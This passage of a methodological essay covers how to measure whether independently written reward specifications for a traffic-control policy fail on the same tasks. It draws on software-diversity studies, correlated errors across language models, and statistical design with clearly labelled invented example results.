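| Source materials | A handbook has no example that measures waiting time | Yes |
| Task wording | "Improve the flow of traffic" suggests rewarding speed | Yes |
| Tools | A simulator displays speeds but not waiting times | Yes |
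| A model's developer | The developer trains all its models to prefer short formulas | Only along with everything else the developer does |
| Base model | Two models built from the same one inherit its gaps | Yes, if several base models get the same further training |
| Training data | Most traffic examples in the data reward speed | Yes, for someone who can train models |

Comparing existing groups can't by itself separate these causes. If traffic engineers' rewards overlap more with each other than with economists' rewards, the cause could be their profession, a shared handbook or a shared simulator. If every engineer used one simulator and every economist used another, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of profession from the effect of software. If both groups used both simulators, an analyst can adjust for the difference, but only if somebody recorded who used which.

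Comparing groups won't reveal a cause that affects all of them. Bishop describes a reactor-protection project with teams in England, Norway and Finland. Testing the finished programs against each other found no design errors. All seven faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements specification, and two of them appeared in more than one program. Comparing the teams by nationality would not have revealed that the specification was the cause. To measure the effect of its wording, the researchers would have had to give the teams different wordings.

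### Which language models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* offers the largest comparison of existing models. It uses three datasets:

| Dataset | Models | Items per model | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time when both are wrong (13% by random guessing) |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong (33% by random guessing) |
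| Résumé screening | 20 | 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job | Correlation of about 0.65 for two averagely accurate models from different companies |

The researchers then used regression to predict each pair's similarity from what the two models had in common. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement. Accuracy mattered far more there, with two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing 13.5 points more often than two average models. In the résumé data, sharing a developer made no clear difference.

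None of these figures establishes a cause. A developer's models share data, training methods and staff, and the regression can't show which of these matters. The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the association with accuracy, which is that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and better models may choose them more often.

Public information about a model's background can also be incomplete. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them. The regression treats them as models from different developers, so if they do share an origin, cases like this lead it to underestimate the effect of a shared origin.

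*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that models from three developers made similar forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation.

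These correlations exaggerate how many mistakes the models share, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the answers are yes, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Calculating the correlation separately for the yes and no questions would remove this effect, and both correlations in the example would be zero. The résumé data have a similar problem, because one bad human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

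All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared bias. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, and says the study cannot separate them. The models are alike in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which cause is responsible.

Spiro also compared the models' average bias on each of five topics with that of human forecasters. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to be confident about why, but the models might have learned human biases from their training data. If they did, a person and a model who each write a reward have less separate backgrounds than they seem to.

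### Requiring programmers to work differently

In software engineering, forced diversity means requiring teams to use different languages, methods or designs, instead of only keeping the teams apart. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) studied 89,402 programs written in C, C++ or Pascal for 60 problems. People around the world had submitted the programs to a website that checks solutions automatically.

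They first calculated how much less often two randomly chosen programs fail together than a single program fails. Pairing reduced failures by a factor of about 100 when the average program failed on less than one input in 1,000. They then asked whether choosing the programs' languages would reduce failures further. As a baseline, they randomly divided the programs into groups of the same sizes as the three language groups, so any further gain would have to come from the languages or the people who used them.

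| Languages in the pair | Reduction in failures, relative to random groups |
|---|---|
| C and C | 0.95 |
| C++ and C++ | 0.97 |
| Pascal and Pascal | 0.97 |
| C and C++ | 1.02 |
| C++ and Pascal | 1.07 |
| C and Pascal | 1.13 |

Even the best combination therefore reduced joint failures by only about 12% (1 − 1/1.13) beyond what separate development had achieved.

One of the problems shows why the gain was so small. C and C++ programmers made many mistakes in writing loops that Pascal programmers almost never made. But the most common mistake, made in about a third of the first attempts that the researchers classified, was assuming that the first of two input numbers would be the smaller one. That mistake comes from how people read the problem, so changing the language doesn't prevent it. Bishop's review of earlier experiments also found that shared faults came mainly from the specification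 and had little to do with the language. Forgetting the on-ramps is the same kind of mistake, so having two specifiers write their rewards in different programming languages probably wouldn't help much.

The programmers chose their own languages, so even the 12% may not be an effect of language. On that problem, 85% of the C programmers eventually submitted a correct program, compared with 73% of the Pascal programmers. The researchers compared groups with similar average failure rates, which limits the influence of skill but not of other differences between the programmers. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), a doctoral thesis that includes the article, also looks briefly at whether programmers from different countries made different mistakes. Van der Meulen's impression was that there was little to find, but he gave no figures.

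Other requirements can have larger effects. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) tested several requirements and combinations of them on another large set of programs. Some combinations reduced the failure rate of pairs much more than separate development alone. But the gains varied widely between requirements and between problems, and the researchers rejected the rule that more diversity is always better.

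Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, came closer to a controlled experiment by assigning the methods himself. He used genetic programming, which repeatedly scores a population of programs and recombines the best ones, to produce controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. Each method was a combination of seven two-way choices. Some choices changed what a program could use, such as subroutines. Two changed the penalties in the score, which made them small changes to the reward specification. Feldt produced 15 programs with each of 29 methods and ran all 435 on the same 10,000 simulated landings.

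On average, two programs from the same method failed together on 5.09% of landings, compared with 4.82% for two programs from methods that differed in one choice. This relative reduction of about 5% may not be real. Feldt appears to have calculated the first figure by squaring each method's observed failure rate on each landing. With 15 programs per method, this pairs a program with itself one time in 15. If the average program failed on about 9% of landings, these self-pairs would explain the whole difference. Comparisons of same-background and cross-background pairs should therefore exclude self-pairs.

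### Assigning part of the background at random

Suppose a researcher recruits 20 traffic engineers and 20 economists to write rewards for the same 1,000 road layouts. Within each profession, a random ten receive a handbook whose examples measure speed, and the other ten receive one whose examples measure waiting time. Everyone gets the same task description, simulator and amount of time.

Because the researcher assigns handbooks at random, the groups that receive them differ beforehand only by chance. Professions can't be assigned, so any difference between engineers and economists is only an association and could have many causes. Recruiting from both is still useful because the researcher can then test whether the handbooks have the same effect in each profession.

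The 40 specifiers form 780 pairs. The table gives invented averages for the number of layouts on which both rewards in a pair fail:

| | Same handbook | Different handbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Same profession | 40 | 20 |
| Different professions | 36 | 18 |

Giving two specifiers different handbooks halves their joint failures. Pairing an engineer with an economist reduces joint failures by 10%.

Randomization shows that the handbooks caused the first reduction, but not how. One handbook might lead to better rewards, so the researcher also needs the failure rate for each handbook. If the two rates are equal, as we can assume here, the reduction comes from the rewards failing on different layouts.

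### When a difference in skill looks like diversity

Now suppose that the engineers' rewards fail on 75 layouts each and the economists' on 120. Here are the results for pairs with the same handbook, separated by profession:

| Pair | Joint failures expected under independence | Observed | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 5.6 | 22.5 | 4 |
| One of each | 9.0 | 36 | 4 |
| Two economists | 14.4 | 57.6 | 4 |

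The apparent benefit of mixing professions comes entirely from the difference in skill. Mixed pairs have 36 joint failures, compared with an average of 40 for the two kinds of same-profession pair. But pairs of engineers have fewer than mixed pairs, and the overlap ratio is 4 in every row.

A wider gap between the groups' failure rates would have a larger effect. If one group's rewards failed on 5% of tasks and the other's on 20%, and all failures were independent, same-background pairs would average 21 joint failures per 1,000 tasks and mixed pairs would average 10.

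Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, derive the same pattern for the chance that both programs in a pair contain a fault. If two development methods produce faulty programs with probabilities q_A and q_B, and one program comes from each method, both are faulty with probability q_A × q_B. If each developer instead picks a method by coin toss, the probability is ((q_A + q_B)/2)², which is larger whenever q_A and q_B differ. Using both methods is therefore a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which is better. Its success isn't evidence that the methods lead to different mistakes, and someone who knew that one method was much better might do best to use it for both programs.

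A stricter test is whether mixed pairs fail together less often than both pairs of engineers and pairs of economists. If the engineers' rewards were at least as reliable as the economists' on every layout, replacing one of two engineers with an economist could never lower the expected number of joint failures. So if mixed pairs fail together less often than pairs of engineers, by more than chance would explain, the economists' rewards must be more reliable on some layouts.

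For example, suppose the engineers' rewards fail 60% of the time on one set of 100 layouts and 20% of the time on another 100, while the economists' rates are reversed. Neither group fails anywhere else. Every reward then fails on 80 layouts on average, but pairs from one profession fail together on 36 + 4 = 40 layouts, and mixed pairs on 12 + 12 = 24. In van der Meulen and Revilla's study of C and Pascal programs, mixed pairs also did slightly better than pairs from either language. This comparison can miss real diversity when one group is much weaker, because that group's extra failures may outweigh the benefit of its different strengths.

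### Checking that the manipulation worked

If the handbooks make no difference to joint failures, the specifiers may have ignored them. Experimenters should record how long each specifier uses the handbook and ask a few questions about its contents after the specifier submits a reward. Asking earlier could draw attention to the handbook and change the result.

The researcher also needs to know whether the handbooks changed the rewards. A rater who doesn't know who received which handbook can list the quantities that each reward measures. If 16 of the 20 people with the speed handbook reward average speed, compared with seven of the other 20, the manipulation clearly influenced what they wrote. The combination of results then shows where any effect stopped:

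| Specifiers read the handbooks | Rewards measure different things | Joint failures fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The study didn't test the handbooks |
| Yes | No | No | Specifiers read the handbooks but relied on what they already knew |
| Yes | Yes | No | The rewards look different but fail on the same tasks |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The handbooks changed the mistakes |

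The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never opened the handbook. People who ignore a handbook may be the most experienced, so dropping them could bring back the difference in skill that randomization removed. Specifiers who work in the same office could also share handbooks, so it helps to recruit from many workplaces.

Language models make some of this easier, because a researcher can give one model different source documents in hundreds of separate sessions, with no memory carried between them. To test the effect of training data, the researcher could train copies of one base model on different data. Each version would need several random seeds, because reward models that differ only in their pretraining seed already disagree somewhat.

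### Why a persona may not change the errors

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an economist, but it doesn't give the model an economist's education. Using one model for all 40 specifiers costs almost nothing, but every reward then comes from the same network, with the same gaps in what it learned.

Suppose a model writing as a traffic engineer rewards average speed on the highway. Writing as an economist, the same model penalizes the total time that drivers on the highway lose to congestion, valued at the average hourly wage. The two rewards share almost no wording, but both encourage blocking the ramps because neither counts the cars that never reach the highway.

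Some evidence suggests that prompts have a limited effect on how varied one model's work is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings didn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues measured variety rather than errors, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards. A persona would also have to overcome the strong correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found between the errors in one model's repeated answers.

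A persona could still help by prompting a model to consider something it knows but rarely mentions, such as how long people wait. To find out, a researcher could compare joint failures for three kinds of pair, with these invented results:

| Pair of rewards | Joint failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt, separate sessions | 45 |
| Same model, different personas | 43 |
| Different models, same prompt | 25 |

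Here the personas barely help, however different the rewards look. The first row is needed as a baseline because two sessions with the same prompt also produce somewhat different rewards, and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of the persona. The researcher should also compare failure rates, since a persona such as "a beginner" may just make the model perform worse. Adding prompts that reword the request without mentioning a persona would show whether any improvement comes from the persona or from the new wording.

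## A complete study with sample sizes and analysis

The following study is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It measures how often separately written traffic rewards fail together and tests whether specifiers with different backgrounds write rewards that fail together less often.

### The protocol

Researchers recruit 24 traffic engineers, each from a different workplace. To create the two backgrounds, they give 12 engineers chosen at random the speed handbook from the earlier example and give the other 12 the waiting-time handbook. Each engineer practises on ten road layouts that nobody else sees. All other conditions are the same for everyone.

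The specifiers never see the oracle or the 1,200 test layouts. The oracle fails a policy on a layout if the average commute, including time spent waiting on ramps, is longer than it would be with human drivers alone.

The researchers train five policies on each reward, using a different random seed for each policy. Every policy trains on all 1,200 layouts, so an unfamiliar road can't cause a failure. A reward fails on a layout if at least three of its five policies fail there.

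The researchers also train five control policies directly on the oracle's measure to find layouts where the algorithm fails even with a correct reward. They replace those layouts before the study begins. Twelve other engineers, who get no handbook, write rewards used only to estimate how hard each layout is. The study needs 185 training runs: 120 for the main rewards, 60 for the difficulty estimates and five for the controls.

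Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their plan, a practice called preregistration.

| | |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The oracle and the three-of-five rule; the layouts; the training algorithm and its settings; the difficulty strata; the rule for matching exploits; the main analyses; how much dependence counts as small |
| Randomized | Handbooks; practice layouts; training seeds; which labeller sees which policy, and in what order |
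| Recorded | Every version of every reward; time spent with the handbook; the oracle's verdict on every policy and layout; every policy's score under all 24 rewards; a description of each exploit |

With two oracles, three sets of strata and two matching rules, a researcher could choose among 12 analyses after seeing the data. The plan should therefore say which tests are primary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does this for a comparison of AI models, correcting the primary tests for multiple comparisons and treating the others as exploratory.

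The researchers should also publish the full table of verdicts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that results for individual items let others check whether each item works as intended. In this study, they could find a layout that fails sound policies because of a simulator bug.

### How many tasks one pair needs

Suppose two rewards each fail on 5% of tasks. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.25%, and the researchers want to detect a true rate of twice that, 0.5%. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a simple approximation for the number of tasks is

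n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p₀(1 − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the joint failure rate under independence and p₁ is the joint failure rate the study aims to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₀ = 0.0025 and p₁ = 0.005, n is about 3,100.

The estimate of 3,100 tasks is too low. The formula treats the two 5% failure rates as known, though the study has to estimate them. It also assumes that the number of joint failures is normally distributed, with the same variance under independence as when joint failures are twice as common. But with 3,100 tasks, the expected number is only about 8 under independence and 16 at the doubled rate. The Poisson distribution, which suits small counts, gives a power of about 70%. Allowing for the greater variance at the doubled rate raises the requirement to about 4,000 tasks.

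If both rewards fail at rate p, the simple formula is close to 7.85/p², so failures that are ten times rarer require a hundred times as many tasks:

| Failure rate of each reward | Joint failure rate under independence | Tasks needed to detect twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 780 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 3,100 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 78,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 7.8 million |

With 1,200 layouts and a 5% failure rate, chance alone would produce an average of three joint failures per pair. The study would detect a doubling of that number in any one pair only about 40% of the time, so the analysis depends on combining pairs.

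### Why 276 pairs are not 276 experiments

The 24 specifiers form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs, but each specifier belongs to 23 of them. If one engineer writes an unusually bad reward, joint failures tend to rise in all 23 of that engineer's pairs. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, describe the same problem in research on international conflict, where a new leader in one country can change its relations with every other country.

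Let r be the correlation between the joint-failure counts of two pairs that share a specifier. Each pair shares a specifier with 44 others, so the variance of the average count is 1 + 44r times what it would be if the pairs were independent. If r is 0.2, the variance is 9.8 times as large, and the 276 pairs estimate the average about as precisely as 28 independent pairs would.

All the pairs also share the same layouts, so a single layout on which all 24 rewards fail adds 276 joint failures to the total. Recruiting more specifiers wouldn't reduce this source of uncertainty, because their rewards would share that layout too.

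Aronow and colleagues give a formula for standard errors that accounts for pairs that share a member. In their simulations it was quite reliable with about 50 to 100 units, which is more than the 24 specifiers here. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (Dekker and Krause, 2026) covers counts for pairs, the kind of data this study produces. With 20 members per network, a similar formula gave about half the true variance and sometimes gave zero or a negative number. Treating the test statistic as normally distributed gave false-positive rates of up to 96% in some of the paper's simulations.

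### Resampling whole specifiers and whole tasks

The basic data are a table with 24 rows, one for each reward, and 1,200 columns, one for each layout. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. Drawing individual cells, or individual pairs, would ignore everything they share. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, instead draws whole rows and whole columns:

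1. Draw 12 specifiers with replacement from each handbook group.
2. Draw 1,200 layouts with replacement.
3. Build a new table from the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet, and recalculate the overlap ratio, including the expected count.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval.

If the draw includes a specifier twice and a layout three times, their shared cell appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains this with a similar example.

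The analyst also has to exclude self-pairs, which occur whenever a draw includes the same specifier twice. Suppose each reward fails on 60 layouts, and two rewards with the same handbook fail together on 12. A self-pair would share all 60 failures. In a typical draw, one in 12 same-handbook pairs would be a self-pair, which would raise the average number of shared failures from 12 to 16.

Owen's model shows how much the choice of method matters. It treats each cell as an overall average plus an effect of the row, an effect of the column and leftover noise. If these have variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E², the average failure rate has variance

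σ_A²/24 + σ_B²/1,200 + σ_E²/28,800

Only the noise averages out over all 28,800 cells. With invented variances of 0.0003, 0.0062 and 0.041, the results are:

| Method | Standard error of the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| True value under the model | 0.44 percentage points |
| Resampling individual cells | 0.13 |
| Resampling rows and columns | 0.47 |

Resampling rows and columns slightly overstates the uncertainty. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no exact bootstrap exists for this kind of data. An interval that is slightly too wide is a much smaller problem than one that is less than a third of the right width.

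By the same formula, doubling the number of layouts would reduce the standard error from 0.44 to 0.40, while doubling the number of specifiers would reduce it to 0.35. But the additional specifiers would require 120 more training runs, whereas extra layouts mainly add evaluation time. To choose sample sizes for the overlap ratio itself, researchers can simulate data from a model like this, run the whole analysis on each simulated dataset, and count how often it detects the effect they care about.

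### Shuffling the handbook labels

A permutation test can show whether the handbooks made a difference. The analyst keeps the table of failures fixed, randomly reassigns the 24 handbook labels, and recalculates the difference between same-handbook and different-handbook pairs. There are about 2.7 million ways to divide the 24 specifiers into the two groups, so their small number doesn't limit the calculation.

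The analyst must shuffle the handbook labels across specifiers, not the "same handbook" and "different handbook" labels across pairs. Shuffling the pair labels could mark specifiers 1 and 2 as sharing a handbook, and 2 and 3 as sharing a handbook, but 1 and 3 as having different ones, which no assignment of handbooks could produce.

Because the researchers assigned the handbooks at random, the test is valid even in a small sample, but only for the hypothesis that the handbooks changed nothing at all. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (Guo, Toulis and Wang, 2026) points out that weaker hypotheses generally need modified tests. Here, a small p-value could mean only that one handbook led to worse rewards.

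### A model with crossed random effects

A regression model can estimate the separate contributions of specifiers, layouts and handbooks:

log-odds that reward i fails on layout j = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + c_hj

Here aᵢ is higher for specifiers who write worse rewards, bⱼ is higher for harder layouts, and c_hj is the extra difficulty of layout j for people with handbook h. These effects are random because the model treats each set as a sample from a distribution, and crossed because every specifier is paired with every layout. If c varies substantially between layouts, people with the same handbook tend to fail on the same layouts, beyond what general difficulty explains.

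Including effects for individual members can also make a study much more sensitive. In one set of simulations by Dekker and Krause, doing so raised power from at most 32% to at least 99.9%. But this model assumes particular distributions and misses mistakes that two specifiers share for reasons unrelated to the handbooks, so it is best used as a check on the simpler analyses.

### The analysis in order

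The researchers start with the individual failure rates, because every later figure depends on them. They then calculate the overlap, adjust it for difficulty, compare the handbooks, and test how much the results depend on their definitions.

| Step | Invented result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, speed handbook | 5.1% | 3.9–6.3% |
| Failure rate, waiting-time handbook | 4.9% | 3.7–6.1% |
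| Overlap ratio | 3.5 | 2.6–4.6 |
| Overlap ratio adjusted for difficulty | 1.4 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Reduction in joint failures from using different handbooks | 25% | 4–41% |
| Overlap ratio with human reviewers as the oracle | 2.9 | 2.1–3.9 |
| Handbook reduction, counting only joint failures with the same flaw | 31% | 6–50% |
| Handbook reduction, counting only joint failures with the same behaviour | 33% | −4 to 57% |

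The average pair of rewards fails together on 10.4 layouts, compared with 3.0 expected if failures were independent. Assuming independence only within each difficulty stratum raises the expected number to 7.4. Differences in difficulty therefore account for about 4.4 of the joint failures, and 3.0 remain unexplained. Some of those could still reflect difficulty, since 12 rewards give only a rough estimate of how hard a layout is.

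Pairs with the same handbook fail together on 12 layouts on average, and pairs with different handbooks on 9 (permutation test, p = 0.02). Since the two groups' failure rates are almost equal, this difference is fairly good evidence that the handbooks changed which layouts the rewards fail on. But even pairs with different handbooks fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

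Changing the oracle lowers the overlap ratio but doesn't change the conclusion. The rule for matching exploits matters more, because requiring the same behaviour leaves fewer joint failures to count. The estimated benefit of using different handbooks is similar under both rules, but with fewer joint failures the interval includes zero. The researchers could reasonably claim that the handbooks affected joint failures, but not that they changed how often specifiers share a particular exploit.

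The last check is to repeat the analysis without each specifier in turn.

### Concluding that dependence is small

If a test finds no significant dependence, the rewards may be nearly independent, or the study may be too small to detect their dependence. Suppose two rewards never fail together on the 1,200 layouts. The 95% upper limit on their joint failure rate is about 3/1,200 = 0.25%, which is also the rate expected of two independent rewards that each fail 5% of the time. Even zero joint failures would provide only modest evidence that the pair fails together less often than independent rewards would.

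To conclude that dependence is small, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an overlap ratio they would still call small, then check whether the whole 90% interval falls below that margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so the chance of wrongly declaring a ratio at the margin to be small is about 5%. With a margin of 1.5, some possible results are:

| 90% interval for the adjusted ratio | Significantly above 1? | Conclusion |
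|---|---|---|
| 0.6–2.4 | No | The study is too imprecise to tell |
| 0.8–1.3 | No | Any positive dependence is small |
| 1.1–1.3 | Yes | Dependence exists but is small |
| 1.2–1.7 | Yes | Dependence exists and may not be small |

The invented study belongs in the last row.

The margin should depend on how the rewards will be used. If a city can tolerate joint failures on 0.4% of layouts, and each reward fails on 5%, the unadjusted overlap ratio has to be below 1.6. The rewards in the example clearly exceed that limit. For research on shared mistakes, a margin for the adjusted ratio makes more sense.

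Showing that dependence is small usually takes more data than detecting large dependence. For one pair of independent specifications that each fail on 5% of tasks, the earlier approximation gives a sample size of about 9,900 tasks to show with 80% power that the ratio is below 1.5.

### Joint failures too rare to measure

Some systems need far lower failure rates than any such study can measure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. An earlier version of the argument, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), works through a statistical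 test that needs three failures, which would take 342 years.

Using several programs may avoid the problem if they fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion runs, and testers could calculate that rate by measuring each program's failure rate separately and multiplying. At one run per second, the probability of a system failure in an hour would be about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about one in 100.

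Butler and Finelli object that testers would first have to establish independence. The system fails whenever any two programs fail together, so each pair's joint failure rate must be no higher than the rate required of the whole system. Measuring a joint rate that low takes as much testing as measuring the system directly.

Extrapolating from a shorter test is risky. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence then predicts that a pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure, even though the pair fails together a thousand times as often as independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that for software this reliable, experiments can refute a model of joint failures but never confirm it.

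By the same arithmetic, researchers would need about 3 million tasks without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two rewards fail together on fewer than one task in a million. Simulation can make running that many tasks feasible. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing their aircraft requirement would take 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs per second, but 1.32 years for one that handles one input per day.

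Faster computers have made more of this testing possible since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that doubts about the oracle and the testing software then matter more. If an oracle overlooks one kind of bad behaviour, 3 million clean results are no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

The best reply to Butler and Finelli avoids measuring joint failures at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a safety system with a complex channel A and a very simple channel B, either of which can prevent an accident. Testing can show how often A fails. B may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it never fails in a way that matters. If p_A is the probability that A fails on a given case, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, then

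P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection doesn't vary from case to case. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one case doesn't change the probability that B has a flaw somewhere. The bound allows for the worst possibility, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Butler and Finelli said that the only hope was to rewrite the problem in terms of quantities that moderate testing could estimate. The bound comes close to doing this, although p_B depends on proofs and expert judgement as well as tests.

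For traffic, A could be a detailed reward and B a simple rule that gives the lowest possible score whenever a car waits more than ten minutes. A policy would have to satisfy both. If A fails on one task in 1,000, and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

But both rewards could rest on the same misunderstanding of what commuters need. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for causes common to both channels, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a conservative value for C when engineers have studied a system's critical safety requirements in great detail. Few reward designers could justify a number that low. If C is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and improving either reward hardly changes it.

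*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) also limits the argument to special cases where one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. The argument could apply to a narrow requirement, such as a limit on waiting time, but is unlikely to apply to a reward meant to capture everything people want from a road network.
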